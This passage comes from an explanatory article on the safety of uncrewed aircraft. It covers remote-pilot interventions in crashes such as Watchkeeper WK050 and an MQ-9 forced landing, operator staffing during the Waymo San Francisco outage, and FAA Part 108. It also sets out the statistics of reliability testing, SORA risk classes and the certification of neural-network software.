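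Alexander and colleagues think her problem applies strongly to uncrewed aircraft. A pilot or air traffic controller interacts with the system all the time, but the supervisor of an autonomous aircraft is more like the operator of a nuclear plant, who does very little until something goes wrong.

The loss of an American RQ-4B Global Hawk on 6 August 2021 is a good example. According to the Air Force's summary, reprinted by CHIRP, the pilot's workstation locked up after several requests for detailed status reports in a short time, and the aircraft turned for home on a pre-programmed route. It did not descend as planned because the pilot had not cut the locked-up station's control link, so it reached the final approach too high and began a go-around, the standard climb away for another landing attempt.

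A second crew then took control from another station. The pilot sent a command that overrode the aircraft's altitude instead of sending a new route. This left the aircraft about 4,000 feet too high for the next approach, and neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed. The aircraft, worth about $64 million, followed its landing logic, overshot the runway and crashed in a field 6.8 miles away.

The investigators blamed the crew's choice of command and the instructor's failure to correct it. CHIRP adds that the pilots did not understand the control logic and were increasingly unable to keep up with what the aircraft was doing, and that a pilot on board might have been less likely to miss the altitude. It argues that if highly trained military crews make such mistakes, civilian operators who fly aircraft beyond their own sight will also need very good training.

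Practising manual control also carries risk. On 20 August 2025 a pilot at Llanbedr in Wales watched an Ultra Mk2 drone fly circuits automatically, then took manual control to fly some for familiarisation. According to the AAIB, the left wing dropped after a correction on the second approach, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground and caught fire. Although this doesn't prove that the pilot was at fault, it shows why an operator might prefer simulators, which are safe but reproduce only the behaviour that someone has programmed into them.

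Accident reports can show what successful interventions by remote operators have in common, but not how often operators help, because many successes are never investigated. On 29 December 2020, for example, a Tekever AR5 was circling near Lydd Airport in Kent when both engines shut down, probably because of a single onboard data error. AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2* (2021) reports that a pilot on the ground took control and landed it without damage. He was already watching the aircraft, so he didn't need an alarm or a camera picture to know where it was.

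### Ten minutes without an engine

An MQ-9 crew managed something similar from another continent in August 2025. White (2026) summarises the accident report in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*. The crew was at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, and the aircraft was on a 19-hour mission over the Middle East, its first since technicians had fitted a new engine. A wire in the fuel system, probably worn by rubbing, short-circuited. The fuel system shut down and the engine stopped.

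The crew tried twice to restart the engine. They flew the aircraft without power for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing that buckled the landing gear. Investigators found that nothing the crew did could have restored power. American forces recovered the sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest of the $23 million aircraft at the landing site.

The aircraft was lost, but it failed fairly safely because it came down under control. At the glide speed and ratio assumed earlier for an aircraft of this size, it would travel about 30 km and lose 2,000 m of height in ten minutes. A two-second link delay is only 0.3% of that time. The crew had also been flying the aircraft when the engine stopped, so they did not first have to work out where it was.

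An autopilot can fly a glide, possibly better than a person relying on a delayed picture, so none of this proves that the aircraft needed a human crew. People have more of an advantage in decisions about the glide, such as when to give up on the engine and commit to a place to land.

A remote pilot who has time to decide may still decide badly. Another MQ-9, lost on 27 June 2018, had an oil leak, and the head of the US Air Force investigation found that the pilot's "lack of assertiveness" contributed substantially to the accident.

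### An engine cut at 12 metres

The crew of a Watchkeeper made matters worse by stepping in. WK050 crashed during a test at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted inquiry report in response to a freedom-of-information request. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* gives the sequence:

1. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point, and its computer did not register the landing.
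2. Near the end of the runway, the software aborted the landing, increased engine power and began to climb away.
3. At a height of 12 m, the pilot cut the engine.
4. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree, 900 m beyond the intended landing point and near a school.

The inquiry concluded that, without the engine cut, the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could have made another approach. The computer had failed to detect a real landing, the opposite of the error that destroyed WK031 and WK006, but the go-around was a safe response. Cutting the engine at 12 m left very few options, because an aircraft that glides ten metres for each metre of height can cover only about 120 m from there.

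The crew may have made this decision because an aircraft that runs almost the length of a runway and then suddenly climbs could look out of control, particularly to someone who believes it has landed. This is an inference, but it matches Bainbridge's warning that people can't check an automatic decision without knowing what it was based on. Janes quotes Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, as saying that Watchkeeper gave its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity".

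Watchkeeper crews can't take over and steer, either. The online forum thread *Another Watchkeeper down* quotes a passage, attributed to one of the service inquiries, saying that crews "have no way of taking control from the autopilot". The right choice was to abort on WK006 after the master override, but to leave the aircraft alone on WK050. The crew of WK031 learned of the crash from a radio call and only then tried to cut the engine, according to FlightGlobal.

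A confirmation step might have saved WK050 by giving the crew another moment to see that a go-around was under way. At Goodwood, the spotter had between 2 and 5 seconds to cut the Airspeeder's power, and the same step could have used up most of that time. Designers could require confirmation only when the aircraft is carrying out a recovery and its own checks detect no fault. This would have helped on WK050, but it would also delay a necessary cut if those checks were wrong.

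A human can still improve a decision to end a flight by checking what is below the aircraft. On 11 December 2025, a fixed-wing test drone over Salisbury Plain developed a navigation fault and flew out of its geofence. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator first tried to regain control, then confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area and ended the flight. The drone fell without reaching a town. The company has since added a fallback to other navigation sources and, according to the AAIB, a clear alert for the remote pilot.

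### When every aircraft asks at once

Delivery companies want one person to supervise many drones, since a pilot for each would cost too much. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a simple upper limit:

number of machines per person = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes + 1

If each drone needs three minutes of help once every five hours, one operator can handle at most 300 ÷ 3 + 1, or 101 drones. This holds only if the drones need help one at a time. Faults in separate motors may be spread out roughly like that, but a storm, a radio failure or a bad software update makes many drones need help at once.

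Suppose a company flies 20 such drones. Together they send four requests an hour, which take 12 minutes to handle. The table shows what happens when all 20 send a request at once and each request still takes three minutes.

| Operators | Share of an ordinary hour each is busy | Wait for the last drone when all 20 ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 57 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 4% | 9 minutes |
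| 20 | 1% | None |

If all 20 drones are hovering with ten minutes of battery left, one operator will start on only four of them in time, even though one seems enough on an ordinary day. Five operators can reach all 20, but each is then idle for 96% of an ordinary day, the condition Bainbridge warned about. Hiring for the worst day therefore raises the wage bill and makes practice more important.

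#### The San Francisco power cut

When one event causes many vehicles to need remote help at once, that help can be delayed. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of the city and darkened its traffic lights. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion.

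The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported over 1,500 stalled Waymo taxis in its summary of a public hearing on the outage, although it is unclear whether this counts separate cars or includes repeated stops by the same car. People had to retrieve taxis by hand in at least 63 cases. One taxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case.

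The power cut may have disrupted the link as well as increasing the number of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, but the published figures do not show how many taxis stalled because of slow replies and how many because of poor connections. More staff would have helped only with slow replies.

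Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car reasonably requested help when it was unsure, and the weakness was a plan that let hundreds of cars depend on the same small group of people. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

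Answering requests in the order they arrive can also be wrong. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. It suggests that this is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software and added a way to rank problems by urgency. It would not disclose how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how it would cope with another outage.

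A hovering drone can't wait an hour for an operator's reply the way a stalled taxi can, although the taxi may block an ambulance. The drone therefore needs a fallback that starts without a reply, such as landing at a site chosen before take-off. Operators can also shorten the queue of aircraft waiting for replies by sending one command to a whole group, or by stopping new launches as soon as replies slow down. However, a wrong group command affects every aircraft that receives it.

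### Supervisors under Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would change how companies get approval to fly and would create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's flights as a whole, and flight coordinators would watch individual flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, so the company would be responsible for training them.

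Under the proposal, the aircraft would fly themselves, and people would send simple commands instead of moving a stick. This avoids the danger of hand-flying through a delayed link, but a coordinator could not rescue an aircraft by flying it, as the MQ-9 and Tekever pilots did, unless the designers had provided a suitable command. The coordinator's most important skill would be judging when to intervene, which is what went wrong on WK050.

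Under the proposal, a delivery company could fly up to 100 active drones with a permit, while larger fleets would need a certificate and closer oversight. The proposal did not set a single ratio of drones to coordinators for all companies. That is sensible for ordinary flying, because a drone that needs help once a month takes less attention than one that needs it every hour. However, it would let a company base its staffing on an average day.

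The FAA reopened part of the proposal for comment in January 2026, so the final terms may differ from these. A company could test whatever ratio it chooses by rehearsing a situation in which every drone needs help at once, then comparing the longest wait with the drones' remaining battery time.

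## How can anyone show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

A regulator who lets drones fly over a town has to judge how often they will crash there. Counting crashes works well for an unreliable aircraft, but a safe one may get through years of testing without a crash, and even that is weaker evidence of safety than most people would expect.

### The hours a test needs

Suppose an aircraft has dangerous failures at random, at an average rate of λ per flight hour. The chance that it flies T hours without one is:

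chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

If this chance is 5% or less, a clean test would be a surprise, so testers can rule out a rate as high as λ with 95% confidence. The chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

hours needed without a failure = 3 ÷ λ

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
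| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. Engineers will usually also correct the fault, and testing of the corrected aircraft then has to start again from zero.

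The last row is the target for airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators want no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, which for a modern airliner can mean up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

Two 1993 papers argued that no test could demonstrate such a rate for software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, also rejected two obvious ways around the problem. Testers can't extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, because the target rate is thousands of times lower than any they have observed. Running several programs and taking a vote doesn't help either, because checking that they fail independently means measuring how often they fail together. Those joint failures should be as rare as the target,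 so the check takes as long as the test it was meant to replace.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a clean test. If the testers knew nothing about the failure rate beforehand and have seen T clean hours, then:

chance of S more clean hours = T ÷ (T + S)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is only one half, and the chance of a billion is 0.001%. Testers can finish a feasible test confident that the failure rate is very low only if they were almost that confident when they started. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a developer's good record or careful working methods, could justify that initial confidence, and found it too weak.

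### What can stand in for the missing hours

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers know something before a test because they have examined the design. If this examination makes them 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, then n hours without a dangerous failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also pass without one. A maker can therefore expand its fleet in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 test hours without a dangerous failure are enough to start, and the first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second.

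Koopman has criticised this staged approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but he accepts it when the prior confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the earliest users face the highest estimated risk, but they consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and then falls.

The weak point is the engineers' 95% confidence in their design. Given that confidence, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours is at most about 3.6% after the clean test, compared with at most 5% without any test, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the engineers' opinion. That opinion can be wrong, as it presumably was for the designers of Ariane 5. If the engineers should have been only 50% confident, the chance of a failure after the same clean test could be as high as 40%.

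Formal proof can justify some of that confidence. It covers every possible input mathematically, while testing covers only a sample. But a proof usually shows only that a program meets its specification, and Watchkeeper's landing software met its specification on the day it flew WK006 into the runway. A proof also relies on assumptions about sensors and surroundings, which someone has to check by other means.

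The most practical answer is to design the aircraft so that its safety depends less on the complex controller. If the controller gets into danger once in 1,000 hours, and a simple guard fails in one of every 1,000 such emergencies, the aircraft crashes once in a million hours. Provided that the guard doesn't fail for the same reasons as the controller, testers can check each rate with about 3,000 hours or trials without a failure, instead of 3 million hours.

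### What two fleets' records can show

Amazon has one of the busiest delivery fleets. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* cites the company's figure of nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, although Javed reports the same number as packages delivered. If each flight lasts ten minutes, the fleet flies about 1,000 hours a day. To show a dangerous failure rate below one in a million hours, it would have to fly for about 3,000 days, or just over eight years, without a single dangerous failure. During that time, Amazon could not make any software change that might affect the failure rate, such as the altitude update that preceded the Pendleton crashes.

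The fleet has already had failures. Suppose it made 300,000 flights in 2026, which fits Amazon's statement that it delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages. Those flights would total 50,000 hours. If the crash at Huntington Woods had been the only one, this record would rule out a crash rate higher than about one per 10,500 hours.

Nobody outside Amazon can be sure that it was the only one. Javed's sources describe an earlier emergency in Michigan, which the company has not confirmed. The FAA requires operators to report an incident if it causes serious injury or more than $500 of damage to anything other than the drone. A crash that destroys only the drone in an empty field may therefore never enter the public record, although the same failure over a street could kill someone.

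The V-BAT, a military drone that takes off vertically and costs about $1 million, presents the opposite statistical problem. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military* (2026) reports that its maker, Shield AI, lost more than 50 in testing or training over 18 months, from an internal fleet of about 200. The company says the V-BAT has flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours fell within the 18 months, that would be one crash per 360 hours. Most were probably flown outside that period, so the true rate was probably higher. With 50 crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the main uncertainty is how many hours the drones flew during the 18 months.

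Shield AI told Reuters that it has a strong safety record and that "operational mishaps are common" for a drone of this kind. It did not comment on the crashes in its own fleet, but said that customers had had only ten mishaps since it upgraded the aircraft in early 2025. It is fair to count the two fleets separately, because a company testing new functions should expect to lose more aircraft than a navy flying established ones. But we can't calculate the customers' exact mishap rate without their flight hours. They can't have flown more than the total of 18,000 hours, so they had at least one mishap per 1,800 hours.

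Crash records are also reliable only if the people who keep them report accurately. Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that Shield AI falsified or removed data in its mishap reports. The company says his claims lack merit.

### How regulators decide without the hours

For airliners, regulators examine how the manufacturer developed the software rather than asking for a measured failure rate. The more harm a mistake could do, the more reviews, tests and independent checks the manufacturer must complete. The safety record of airliners suggests that this generally works, though it did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

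For some delivery drones, the FAA has relied more on test flights. It treated one such drone as a special class of aircraft, and under the criteria it published (FAA, 2022), the maker demonstrates durability and reliability in a long series of flights. The standard practice for planning these flights (ASTM, 2020) assumes a "stable and controlled system configuration", since hours flown on an old design may not apply to a new one. Such a programme can show that an aircraft is reasonably dependable. By the rule above, 1,000 hours without a failure would rule out a rate of about one failure in 330 hours or higher.

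European and British regulators start by assessing the flight rather than the aircraft. They use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The more people a failure could hurt, the stronger the evidence regulators require.

### One delivery flight through SORA

Take a 10 kg delivery drone that is 2 m across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second, and flies at 100 m over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. The classes below follow version 2.5 of the JARUS method, but national versions can differ in detail.

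| Step | Facts about the flight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk without protection | Size, top speed and population density | Class 6 |
| Credit for shelter | Most people are indoors, under roofs that the drone can't break through | Class 5 |
| Credit for a softer impact | A tested parachute slows the fall | Class 4 |
| Air risk without protection | Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet, over a built-up area | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
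| Credit for quiet airspace | Records show that few aircraft fly there | Class b |
| Assurance level | Ground class 4 and air class b | SAIL 3, on a scale from 1 to 6 |

The specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) determines how much the operator has to prove. Air class b also requires a way to avoid other aircraft in flight that removes at least about a third of the remaining collision risk.

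Each point of ground risk represents roughly a tenfold change in danger. Losing any one of the three credits would raise this flight to SAIL 4. An outdoor festival in the suburb, for example, would remove the credit for shelter.

#### What the numbers assume

The method's target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. At SAIL 3, the method assumes that the operator loses control of the drone no more than once in 1,000 hours. Meeting the target then requires that no more than one in 1,000 of those losses of control kills someone.

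A rough calculation shows how the credits make this possible. Suppose a crashing drone of this size sweeps through 65 square metres. At 2,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.13 people on average. If shelter and the parachute each cut the danger tenfold, the figure falls to 0.0013 deaths per loss of control. With one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, that is 1.3 deaths per million flight hours, which is close to the target.

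Assuming that the parachute cuts deaths tenfold is a strong claim. If it opens in time in only 80% of emergencies, it can't cut deaths by more than a factor of five, and the total rises to at least 2.6 per million hours. If an arm folds or a motor stops just after take-off, the aircraft may be too low for the parachute to open in time.

#### What SAIL 3 demands of the design

The British version sets out the design requirements in the CAA's *OSO 5*, one of the safety objectives an operator has to meet.

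| Level | What the design must do | What the operator must show |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL 3 | Keep hazards to a minimum after any failure likely to happen at least once in the aircraft's life | A hazard assessment and a design appraisal, which the CAA may check |
| SAIL 4 | Also detect, report and manage failures, or combinations of them, that could lead to a hazard | A safety assessment by an accepted method, which the CAA will check |
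| SAIL 5 and 6 | Also survive any single failure without catastrophe, and make catastrophic failures extremely improbable | The same, with continuing checks by the CAA |

These requirements cover both the aircraft and outside systems such as satellite navigation. At SAIL 4, the means of detecting dangerous single failures must include pre-flight checks, such as the arm-lock check that was missing before the crash at West Bridgford.

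The CAA attributes about a tenth of losses of control to technical failures, which at SAIL 3 gives one such loss per 10,000 flight hours. Showing this by flying would take 30,000 hours without one. But the design appraisal can be a written justification with diagrams, explaining how the system works and why it meets the requirement. One in 10,000 is therefore the rate a good design should achieve, and nobody has to measure it before flights begin.

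#### Keeping the drone in its area

The assessment so far covers only the suburb, and a drone that flies away may come down somewhere more crowded. SORA therefore has a separate requirement for containment. The operator defines a volume of air for the flight, with a buffer on the ground around it, and then checks who lives or gathers beyond the buffer. In version 2.5, this neighbouring area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, or 5 km if that is farther. For this drone, it extends 5.4 km.

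If the neighbouring area is no more crowded than the suburb, it may be enough that no likely failure takes the drone out of its volume. A large outdoor crowd within 1 km of that volume, such as a full football stadium, could call for stronger containment, which requires that no single failure carry the drone past the buffer. A flight termination system independent of the autopilot is one way to meet that requirement. Beyond 1 km, only the average population density counts.

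A parachute can make containment harder. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground, here 100 m. But the parachute in the earlier example drifted 160 m from that height, so an operator who counts a parachute as a safety measure also needs a wider buffer.

SORA makes operators think about a crash before it happens, and a small company can complete the assessment. Its weakness is that its few broad classes hide large differences. An area that averages 2,000 people per square kilometre can include both an empty golf course and a school playground at lunchtime, so the average understates the danger of a crash in the playground.

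### What makers would declare under Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would rely on manufacturers to declare that their aircraft are safe. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead design and test them to industry consensus standards that the FAA has accepted. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) explains that each manufacturer would then submit a declaration of compliance.

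The proposal also asks for evidence after an aircraft enters service. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide, lists the main duties:

- The manufacturer tests and inspects every aircraft it makes.
- It collects flight data, keeps the data for at least two years and gives them to the FAA on request.
- It lets the FAA into its facilities and shows it the documents behind the declaration.
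- The operator reports its total flight activity every month.

These duties could supply the growing record that Bloomfield and Rushby's staged approach needs. But a declaration of compliance is weak evidence if the standard is weak, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it complies. The FAA would have to use its right to inspect the data, especially after crashes that the public never hears about.

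Under the FAA's proposal, how closely it oversees an operator would depend on drone weight, fleet size and population density. With a permit, a delivery company could fly drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) outside the most densely populated areas. Amazon's MK30 can weigh 82 pounds, so Amazon would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme and validation tests. In its comments on the proposal, Amazon argued that all delivery drones should meet higher safety standards. This would probably improve safety, and it would also raise costs for smaller competitors.

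None of this was in force at the start of December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, had suggested that the final rule would differ little from the public draft, which he calls "very much what's coming" in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

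### Why a neural network doesn't fit the usual evidence

In conventional aviation software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace in the other direction to find code that serves no requirement. For a requirement such as "cut the motors only after landing", an inspector can read the relevant lines and see what they do.

A neural network that recognises clear landing sites may contain millions of numbers, set by training on example images, and no line of code or particular group of those numbers implements the rule "do not land on a playground". The usual measures of test coverage also become meaningless. Testers of ordinary code check that their tests have run every branch of the program, but a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image can run nearly all of the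 code.

The deeper problem is that a neural network's specification is largely implicit in its training data, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. An engineer can verify that the network reproduces the training examples, but those examples can't cover everything the aircraft will meet. Kroll and Berzins also warn that a network will perform worse in service than in the laboratory, because any data set represents the world incompletely.

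Even a very good test result can still allow a high error rate per hour. By the same rule of three, 30,000 images without a mistake show that the network errs on fewer than one image in 10,000. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the network could still make three or four mistakes an hour. Software can ignore a mistake that lasts for one image, but a confusing shadow may fool the network for as long as it stays in view. The test images must also be independent. If all 30,000 come from ten flights on sunny days, they are closer to ten tests than to 30,000.

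The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt the traditional method to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. Engineers define the operating conditions and write requirements for the data, such as how many images must show snow or low sun. They check the data against those requirements, train the network, test it on images it has not seen, and test it again on the computer the aircraft will carry. An inspector can then trace a requirement to a set of images, but still not to a part of the network.

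The guidance covers systems that assist a person or share work with one. A drone that picks its own landing site after losing its link would probably belong to EASA's next level, advanced automation, which EASA has left for later. In November 2025 EASA began to turn the guidance into formal specifications by publishing a proposal for comment.

The standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been writing a joint process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Drafts describe a similar chain from requirements through data to a trained model. They concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before the aircraft enters service, so they would not cover a network that kept adapting in flight.

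These methods should catch careless work, such as training data with no winter images. They can't make the network's reasoning readable or shorten the testing needed to show a very low error rate. For a task whose failure could kill someone, a manufacturer will probably still need a conventional guard around the network, or limits on where the aircraft flies.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

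A simulator can supply more flight hours than any fleet. If 1,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Most of those hours would be uneventful, so researchers usually program the computer to search for situations that lead to failure instead.

In *PGFuzz* (2021), Hyungsub Kim and colleagues at Purdue University searched simulated flights for violations of safety rules in three open-source autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. They collected the rules from the autopilots' documentation, for instance that a parachute must not open while the aircraft is climbing, and wrote each one as a logical formula. Their program varied the settings, the pilot's commands and the surroundings, measured how close each flight came to breaking a rule, and kept the changes that brought it closer. It found 156 previously unknown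 bugs, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them.

That is a lot of bugs for software that many people already fly, and engineers can fix each acknowledged bug before it causes a crash. But the count can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because the program deliberately chose unusual conditions. The simulated flights that Khatiri and colleagues designed to provoke danger can't be used that way either, for the same reason.

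Engineers can correct for this if they know how common the dangerous conditions are. Suppose a search finds that a drone crashes in 2% of encounters with a certain kind of gust. If it meets such a gust once in 10,000 flight hours, the gusts cause two crashes per million hours. The 2% comes from the simulator, but the gust frequency has to come from weather records, and if that frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated crash rate will be too.

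A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the simulator contains only the effects its makers included. A Watchkeeper simulator would have needed a model of laser light reflecting from cloud to reproduce the crash of WK006. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such experiments as often massive but still incomplete. Suppose an aircraft in real flight encounters some effect missing from the simulator once in a million hours, and the effect causes a crash one time in ten. The aircraft will then crash about once in 10 million hours from that cause alone, even if it has flown 3 billion simulated hours without crashing.
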